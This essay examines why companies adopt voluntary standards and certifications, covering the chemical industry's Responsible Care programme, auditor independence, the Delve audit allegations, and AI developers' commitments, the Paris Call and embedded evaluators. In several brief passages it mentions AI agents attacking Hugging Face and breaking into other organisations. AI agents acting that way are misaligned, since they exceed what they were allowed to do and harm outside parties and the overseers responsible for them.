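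Colorado's law, passed in 2024, gave companies a stronger reason to adopt a standard. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. As passed, the law gave a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Even careful companies can discriminate by accident, so the defence could have been useful to many of them. But the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and a company would have to check that the version in force still contains the defence before spending money to qualify for it.

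Neither law as passed required certification for the defence. A company could follow NIST's free framework, keep good records and use those as evidence. A judge might find a certificate more persuasive, but it covers the company's management system, and the case would probably depend on how the company handled a particular product. State defences therefore give companies a stronger reason to follow a framework than to pay an auditor.

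### Doing a little to avoid being made to do more

Companies can also adopt a standard so that legislators see no need for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses an economic model of polluting companies to work out when this makes sense.

In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory cut. If it doesn't, the voluntary cut stands. The public will stay at home when

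benefit of voluntary cut ≥ benefit of compulsory cut − cost of campaigning

Companies that want to prevent a law therefore need to offer only the smallest cut that makes a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose that each percentage point of pollution cut is worth 1 million dollars to the public and costs the companies 0.8 million. A campaign would lead to a law requiring a 50 per cent cut. The companies' best offer depends on how much the campaign would cost.

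| Cost of campaigning | Public's net gain from a campaign | Voluntary cut needed to prevent it | Companies' saving compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | None | None | 40 million |
| 30 million | 20 million | 20% | 24 million |
| 10 million | 40 million | 40% | 8 million |

As campaigning becomes cheaper, the threat of a law becomes more serious and companies make larger voluntary cuts, even though no law ever passes. Looking only at legislation would therefore miss the campaigners' effect on companies.

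Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which this outcome leaves nobody worse off. In the second row of the table, the companies save 24 million. The public gains nothing from the bargain, because its 20 million benefit from the voluntary cut is the same as it would have had left after paying for a campaign. It would have been much better off if legislators had passed the 50 per cent law without a campaign.

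The public can lose if it misjudges what companies are doing. If the companies in the second row promise a 20 per cent cut and deliver 5 per cent, and nobody can measure the difference, the public does not campaign and loses 15 million. It can also lose if companies reverse the cut after interest in a law has faded, since a second campaign may be harder to organise than the first. The people who suffer the harm can also lose if they are not the ones who would campaign, because companies then have to satisfy only the campaigners.

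In an industry with many companies, each would rather let its competitors pay for the voluntary measures that prevent regulation. Voluntary action is therefore more likely when a few companies dominate or when a trade association can put pressure on its members. Frontier AI has few enough developers for the leading ones to negotiate together, but one careless newcomer could still cause an accident that leads to regulation of them all.

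Maxwell and colleagues tested the model with data on toxic chemical releases in American states. They treated membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, because a state with many members already has people ready to campaign. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the model predicts.

The result fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. Members of conservation groups also buy products, sue polluters and work in factories, and any of these could have pushed companies to cut pollution. A more direct test would compare companies' pollution before and after legislators dropped a bill. If companies were cutting pollution because they feared the law, the cuts should slow afterwards.

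A certificate may do more to impress legislators and voters than to satisfy inspectors, who visit the factory themselves. That would fit King and colleagues' finding that stricter state regulation was associated with running an environmental management system but not with having it certified.

The conditions that protect the public are harder to meet in AI than in pollution control. Campaigners can check a factory's voluntary cuts against its reported toxic releases, but they have no such record for AI developers. A factory is also unlikely to remove new equipment once it is installed, whereas a developer can quickly rewrite its safety policy. These problems affect any industry promise made under threat of legislation, including the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the commitments that AI developers made at the White House in 2023.

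The AI Act was already law when companies signed the EU's code of practice, so the code is not a straightforward case of pre-emption. But a company can prepare for a law while also trying to weaken it. In July 2025 the French developer Mistral backed the code, and its chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years.

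### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more likely example of companies trying to prevent regulation, because they signed it while governments were still deciding what to require. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). After the attack on Hugging Face, some American lawmakers also wanted developers to build in a "kill switch".

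The Call, whose full text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the developers that signed it to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training. They also agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to support evaluation by independent experts. The evaluation commitment applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside testers very little access could argue that its existing practice already meets this commitment.

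The Call has no deadlines and, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out, no shared limits on risk, so nobody could use it to show that a developer was late or had released a model that was too dangerous. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up. In the pollution model's terms, companies have offered a cut of unknown size, which could prevent a campaign for stricter rules only if the public thought it was larger than it is.

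The timing and vagueness of the text are what one would expect from companies hoping to avoid mandatory testing, but other parts of it suggest a different motive. The signatories all say they need a clear and predictable regulatory framework, and they commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. A company that wanted no regulation at all would be unwise to sign that. It might sign if it expected some regulation anyway and wanted a single, manageable version, or if it simply wanted to be on good terms with the governments present. The summer's incidents may also have been a reason, since developers whose agents had just broken into other organisations had good grounds to want a reliable way of switching those agents off.

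The first official list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States and China did not sign. The pattern of signing among the large model developers differs from that of the EU's code.

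| Developer | EU code of practice | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
| Amazon, Google | Whole code | Not on either list |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not on either list |
| Meta | Refused | Not on either list |

The Call commits signatories to much less than the code Google and Amazon had already signed, so the burden of complying is probably not why they did not sign the Call. The code offered them easier dealings with a regulator that could fine them, and the Call offers nothing comparable. For these two companies, at least, a legal advantage seems to have been a better reason to sign than the chance to make a law look unnecessary.

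## Do adopters do what the standard says?

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for two ways an organisation's policy can fail. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished them in a 2012 review. In policy-practice decoupling, staff do not do what the policy says. In means-ends decoupling, they do what it says, but this does little to achieve the policy's purpose.

An AI company might have a policy that a reviewer must test every model for dangerous abilities before release. The company could break this policy by releasing models without the test. It could also follow the policy but use a test so easy that dangerous models pass, in which case the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. An auditor can detect skipped tests by comparing release dates with test records. To detect a useless test, someone has to examine the models, which a management-system audit doesn't require.

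Some of the best evidence on both problems comes from the chemical industry, because researchers can compare American companies' promises with the toxic releases they had to report.

### A safety code without inspectors

The American chemical industry launched a safety code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 because the public distrusted chemical companies. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1984 a chemical leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company therefore suffered when a careless one had an accident, and could do little about it alone.

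The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices, on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but gave no targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement with a programme to use less office paper.

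Each company assessed its own progress in following the codes every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outside check was required. *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that at first only the consultant who added up the totals knew how any single company was doing. In 1996 the association began telling a committee of its board which companies were lagging, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never expelled any. Competition law also restricts the penalties that a trade association can impose on its members.

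Many economists would have expected this to fail, because dirty companies could join to hide among clean ones, and members could fill in the forms without doing the expensive work. Other scholars thought peer pressure might be enough. Chief executives of lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of the others, engineers would exchange techniques at workshops, and managers would gradually come to feel responsible for what happened outside the factory.

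### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the releases the plants reported from 1987 to 1996. As in their later ISO 14001 study with Terlaak, they weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

Companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to concentrate on chemicals. Like the factories that certified to ISO 14001, they also polluted more than their peers. Membership offered dirty companies protection as well as advice, because after an accident a member could argue that it had followed the industry's accepted practice.

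To see whether members improved faster, King and Lenox estimated equations of this form:

improvement over the next year = a + b × membership + company characteristics + residual

The coefficient on Responsible Care membership was negative, which means that members improved more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, such as more careful reporting of emissions by members, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

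The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. But after 1990 non-members cut emissions faster than before, while Responsible Care members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and others may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, Responsible Care helped reduce pollution mainly among non-members.

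Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* dealt more directly with the problem that dirty companies were more likely to join. It followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant also becomes cleaner, Responsible Care may be the reason.

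The method could fail if Dow's engineers applied in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey. But that would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, because it would be credited with the engineers' work.

Even so, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no evidence that membership reduced a plant's toxic air pollution per employee. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. When they allowed the effect to differ between periods, they estimated that members' plants polluted 7 to 9 per cent more than comparable plants, enough to cancel at least a year of the industry's usual progress. They later used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

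It is therefore uncertain whether membership made pollution worse, but none of these estimates shows that it helped. Pollution could have risen if regulators paid less attention to members, or if managers treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Membership seems to have been somewhat more useful to the dirtiest plants, perhaps because they had the most to learn. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant improvement at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

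### Fewer accidents

The same researchers found much more favourable results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15 per cent from the same starting point. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of 180 million dollars a year.

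Members of Responsible Care may have worked hardest on the parts of the code that protected their own business. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and close its plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. The code was also a response to the Bhopal gas leak, so managers may have paid more attention to its rules on plant safety than to its rules on waste. This would explain how the code could be associated with fewer accidents but not with less pollution.

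Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. King and Lenox had earlier contrasted the industry with a fishing community. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, so they have to solve the overfishing itself. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people believe about pollution without reducing it.

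### What AI companies promised the White House

The commitments AI companies made to the White House from 2023 had a similar weakness to early Responsible Care, because nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do.

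Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none.

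The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the search ended, so it had much less time than the others to produce evidence.

Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The three questions on this covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff have access. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero.

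A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that hadn't built one could score badly while keeping its commitments.

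Earning a point doesn't prove good conduct either. One question was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. The researchers could judge this from the company's own documents but could not ask the teams. The scores therefore measure how much evidence companies had published for their promises, and only indirectly whether they kept them.

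The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. They may have taken the commitments more seriously. But they were also among the first seven to sign, so they had more time to act, and the commitments were a better fit for large developers like them. The study can't separate these explanations.

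It also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for dangerous abilities even if it hadn't promised the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, including what they changed as a result. The chemical industry went further and brought in outside auditors.

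### When the chemical industry added auditors

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) includes a reply to Lenox's research from Terry Yosie, the vice president of Responsible Care. Yosie wrote that the programme had changed significantly that year, replacing its codes with a modern management system and introducing a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

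*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the certification scheme that followed. It began in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors from independent, accredited firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Companies could choose a version that combined Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

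Because certification became compulsory for members but not for other companies, researchers could compare how the two groups changed:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants

Suppose members' emissions fell by 30 per cent after 2005, while other plants' emissions fell by 28 per cent. Most of the members' improvement would have happened anyway, and certification would account for at most two percentage points of it. Looking only at members would make certification seem far more effective than it was.

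Two studies of third-party certification found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small improvement.

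One possible reason is that, by the time auditing began, the law required companies outside the programme to do most of the same things, so certification could add less. According to Vidovic and colleagues (2013), government rules covered 13 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. Certification might have had a larger benefit in an industry with few legal requirements, as AI still is in many countries.

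Another possibility is means-ends decoupling. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. A company could run such a system properly while setting easy goals, so its practice would match its policy but its emissions could stay the same.

Olivier Boiral's research suggests that an ISO 14001 system can also exist mostly on paper. He interviewed people at nine certified organisations in Canada, and in a 2007 article he asked whether the standard was a "rational myth" of the kind Meyer and Rowan described, adopted largely to appear responsible. Certification had produced a lot of documentation, but employees' daily work was often only loosely connected to it. The interviews show how a site could pass an audit without its employees changing much of what they do, though nine organisations are too few to establish how common this is.

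### Auditors who depend on their clients

The auditors may also have been too lenient, because certifiers usually depend on their clients' fees. Suppose a client has lost two months of test records. A strict auditor would call this a serious failure and delay the certificate, while a lenient one would call it minor. The client will probably prefer the lenient auditor at renewal. After many such decisions, lenient audit firms will have more clients than strict ones, even if nobody at these firms has lied.

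In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

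For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of their measurements, usually within weeks. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles that pollute the air. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers that would let plants pass.

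Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the difference can't just be due to honest auditors ending up in one group. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted the most.

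The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Central payment alone might not have worked if auditors could still invent readings unchecked.

Two differences limit how far the result applies to AI certificates. The Gujarat audits were a legal requirement, and a plant that failed could face serious penalties, so plants had a stronger reason to want a false report. Pollution readings are also easier to check. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether an AI company's risk assessment was adequate. A certifier could still repeat part of the work, for example by sending a second auditor to a random sample of clients to check whether they had really run the tests in their records.

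### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for getting through security audits, of helping to produce fake SOC 2 reports. Software buyers routinely ask vendors for SOC 2 reports. Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026).

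The accuser, writing as "DeepDelver", alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures that never happened. The accusations also covered the auditors, whose signatures and conclusions are supposed to be independent of the company selling the software. DeepDelver claimed that 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature. Some auditors' signatures were allegedly in place before the audit was complete.

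Delve denied wrongdoing and called the accusations misleading. It said that it doesn't issue audit reports but collects information for independent auditors, whom its customers can choose. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve also defended the similar wording in a blog post on 20 March, saying that reports naturally overlap because many customers adopt the same safeguards. Delve described its templates as "starting points only" and said that customers were responsible for changing and completing them.

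That defence is reasonable for some of the text. If two small software companies both require staff to use a second form of identification when they log in, their reports can describe the rule in the same words. DeepDelver's more serious claim was that every report also used identical language about how well a particular safeguard worked, which an auditor is supposed to assess separately for each company. But auditors use stock phrases when they find no problems, so identical wording alone can't prove that no test took place.

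The auditors' working papers and the clients' own records would be better evidence. If a report cited a board meeting, the client's directors would know whether they had held it. If an auditor had tested a safeguard, there should be dated notes of what the auditor looked at. Until such evidence is public, the claims of fabrication remain allegations. Delve removed the "book a demo" button from its website, and its investor Insight Partners took down an article praising the company, but neither action confirms the claims.

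Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says the alleged practices are probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are. It advises buyers to ask who carried out the audit, which systems it covered and when the tests took place. It also suggests looking more closely at any set of reports in which hundreds of companies all had no incidents. A buyer who receives only one report would never see that pattern, but an accreditor or a large customer could find it by comparing many reports, which would take little work now that software can search thousands of pages for repeated text.

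The case concerns data security, but it matters for AI standards because software like Delve's can automate the preparation for any audit that relies on documents. If a company can generate a plausible risk assessment in minutes, the document is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the risk. In Spence's terms, the certificate is a weaker signal because the evidence is easier to fake, unless auditors check more than the paperwork.

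### Where companies used the practices

Adopters sometimes do what the standard says. King and colleagues found that American factories certified to ISO 14001 were more likely than others to have a working environmental management system. Responsible Care also changed how chemical companies dealt with the businesses that store and transport their products.

Nash describes a 1995 study of how 16 medium-sized chemical companies had adopted the code. Inside the plants, the results varied widely. Some companies had done little more than document their existing practices, and others used the code mainly to promote their environmental reputation. At the most committed companies, senior managers took an active part and spent significant resources on it. But all 16 had set up audits of how safely their carriers handled chemicals. Many had sent employees to inspect distributors' facilities, and a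 handful had stopped using distributors that didn't meet their criteria.

Nash argues that companies find it easier to impose a code on their business partners than on themselves. A trade association loses fees when it expels a member, but a manufacturer can replace a careless distributor and avoid being blamed for that distributor's next spill.

The distributors responded by writing their own code in 1991, and it soon became stricter than the manufacturers'. In 1995 their association expelled three companies that refused to have their written policies checked. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it later removed nine companies that refused to take part. By April 2000 the firm had completed more than 120 audits and told three companies they needed another. Many distributors wanted a common audit because each manufacturer had been inspecting them under its own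 rules.

Some manufacturers thought even this was too weak, because the auditors checked whether a distributor had the required procedures but not how well they worked. Dow, ExxonMobil and several others therefore negotiated an additional inspection for distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. This inspection described how workers actually unloaded a truck, for example, whereas the ordinary audit could establish only that the distributor had written instructions for doing so.

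A group of 18 manufacturers paid for these inspections and used the reports to decide which distributors to work with. This removed much of the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because the manufacturers wanted to know about problems. Large buyers of AI could similarly share the cost of testing an AI agent they all plan to use, instead of accepting a report the vendor paid for.

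The distributors' scheme had clear advantages over early Responsible Care, including compulsory audits and a real threat of expulsion. It is less clear whether the scheme prevented spills, because when Nash wrote, researchers had not yet compared distributors that followed the code with similar ones that did not.

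## Do some organisations adopt standards from conviction, and does it change the result?

Conviction is the hardest motive to document, because companies that lack it also profess it. It could still affect which practices continue after an audit. Managers who want the practices themselves should keep up even those the auditor doesn't check, which managers who want only the certificate don't need to do.

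### Why a believer would pay an auditor

A manager who believes in careful testing could order it without hiring anyone from outside, but one reason to hire an auditor is to make the decision harder to reverse. This reason applies only to managers who want the testing to continue. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company persuades colleagues to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. Then a competitor launches early, and the sales director asks for an exception. If the rule exists only in an internal memo, the company can grant the exception without explaining it to anyone outside. If the rule is part of a certified management system, the next surveillance audit may uncover the missing test, and the company will have to explain and correct it.

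Employees can also use an outside standard to persuade their colleagues. An engineer may ask for proper incident records for years and get them only when the certificate depends on them. The engineer acts from conviction, but the finance director may approve the budget just to keep a customer.

A company may also hope that its competitors will follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for years that a careful company can start a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

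If Amodei is right, the first company may act from conviction, but its competitors follow to stop losing recruits. Most companies that adopt the practice would then do so for external reasons, and the race would make AI safer only if unconvinced companies also use the practice properly. Amodei also acknowledges that the race works best when the careful company is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

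### What AI companies and their staff have said

Announcements of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are weak evidence of conviction. Anthropic wrote that its certificate "underscores our commitment to AI safety", but any certified company could write that, whatever its motives. ServiceNow, which sells business software, mentioned responsible development and its customers' trust in the same sentence, so it is unclear whether conviction or commercial interest mattered more.

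Anthropic made a more unusual commitment in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would take in "embedded evaluators" without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These outsiders would have much the same access as employees, and would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. One of his reasons was that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them.

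Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms with them, so this is not quite an external standard, but it lets outsiders see far more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs to.

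Many employees of AI companies seem to share these worries. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. According to the statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure gives people with strong convictions a reason to prefer a common standard to a private policy, because the standard would bind their competitors too.

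Signing a statement takes little effort, but some people have done more. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several companies were organising to raise awareness of the risks, with some urging top executives to pause development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

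Employees' conviction can change a company even if its executives don't share it, because executives need to keep their researchers. An executive who agrees to an outside audit for that reason acts much like one who agrees to it to satisfy a customer.

### What conviction has cost

The best evidence of conviction is a company giving something up for a practice that brings it no reward. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and outsiders have been sceptical. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Critics cited in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* argue that the regulations he proposed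 would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors.

These objections are stronger against Amodei's proposal for industry-wide limits than against embedded evaluators. A leading company could gain from limits that preserve its lead, but Anthropic accepted evaluators before any competitor had to. It may still have expected credit for this from investors and customers.

The terms of the arrangement are better evidence than the essays. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged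 information or the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, has much less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". A company afraid of an AI race would want to remove much the same material as one protecting its trade secrets, so readers can't infer much about Anthropic's motive from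 the redactions. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

Other companies have made similar promises. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same". Soon afterwards OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

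*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had all agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Amodei's race to the top could explain this, but the five companies other than Anthropic also had reasons of their own. President Trump had encouraged companies to work with outside auditors in a voluntary accord that September, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people throughout the industry.

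The access each company gives its auditor should help separate these explanations. A company competing with Anthropic for worried researchers would have to give its auditor nearly as much access as METR has. A company that only wanted to please the White House could hire an auditor and show it very little, because the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### How researchers measure motives

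Researchers who study the older standards usually divide motives into internal and external ones. A company with internal motives wants to work better, for instance by making fewer faulty products or organising its processes, while one with external motives wants something from other people, such as orders or a better image. A company can have internal motives without conviction, since a factory owner who adopts ISO 9001 to save money on faulty parts may have no strong beliefs about quality.

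Researchers usually use a questionnaire in which managers choose or rate reasons for certification from a list, then answer questions about internalisation, the daily use of a standard's practices as opposed to holding the certificate. Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *Internalization of Quality Management Standards*. They found only 26 articles on how deeply organisations used quality standards, compared with more than 800 that treated adoption as a yes-or-no matter. Researchers had not agreed on how to measure internalisation, so the review proposes ten questions, some on whether staff use the standard in their daily work and the rest on whether the organisation uses it to keep improving.

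Some researchers have interviewed employees as well as senior managers. *Internalization of ISO 9000* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2011) draws on 65 interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees, along with observation and 240 documents. This method is slow, but it can reveal when factory workers never open a manual that their manager praises.

Surveys tend to find several motives at once. Fryxell, Lo and Chung (2004) asked 128 facilities in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou why they had sought certification to the environmental standard (*Influence of Motivations for Seeking ISO 14001 Certification on Perceptions of EMS*). Ensuring legal compliance came first, followed by improving their reputation and then their environmental performance, and saving money came last.

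Fryxell and colleagues then compared these motives with how well managers thought each part of their environmental management system worked. Internal motives were associated with most parts of the system. External motives had weaker associations, which tended to be with the earlier steps of the management cycle. However, internal motives had no significant relationship with setting environmental objectives and targets, the part that commits a facility to a particular improvement. One possible explanation is that managers who sincerely want a cleaner factory may still avoid setting targets it might miss.

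### The case that internal motives work better

Tarí and colleagues conclude that organisations with internal motives generally use a standard more fully and gain more from it, while the effects of external motives are less clear. A 2011 study they reviewed, by Daniel Prajogo, found that external motives brought no operational benefits. In another, Olivier Boiral and Marie-Josée Roy divided firms into four groups by the strength of both kinds of motive. Firms with little of either were prone to problems with bureaucracy, which suggests that an external motive may be better than none.

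Heggen, Sridharan and Subramaniam (2018), in *To the letter vs the spirit*, examined how conviction might work by comparing two large Australian forestry firms under the same environmental standards, using interviews, internal documents and audit reports. One firm kept to the letter of the standards and the other achieved their spirit. Heggen and colleagues traced the difference to how far the founding directors and senior managers treated environmental responsibility as part of the business. Where leaders did this and spread the same values through the firm, staff at different levels contributed their expertise, and the firm's controls checked compliance and also helped staff learn and improve.

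The more committed leaders still cared about profit, so they weren't simply choosing belief over money. A comparison of two firms also can't show how often leaders' values make this difference, and other differences between the firms may have affected the result.

The surveys cover more organisations but have a problem of their own, because the same manager often describes both the motive and the result. Some managers give a rosier account of everything than others do:

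reported internal motive = real internal motive + rosiness

reported result = real result + rosiness

Even if real motives were unrelated to real results, optimistic managers would score high on both and modest ones would score low on both, producing a correlation that came entirely from the managers' outlook. Memory can have a similar effect, because a manager whose factory improved after certification may later remember improvement as the reason for seeking it.

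### The Spanish organisations

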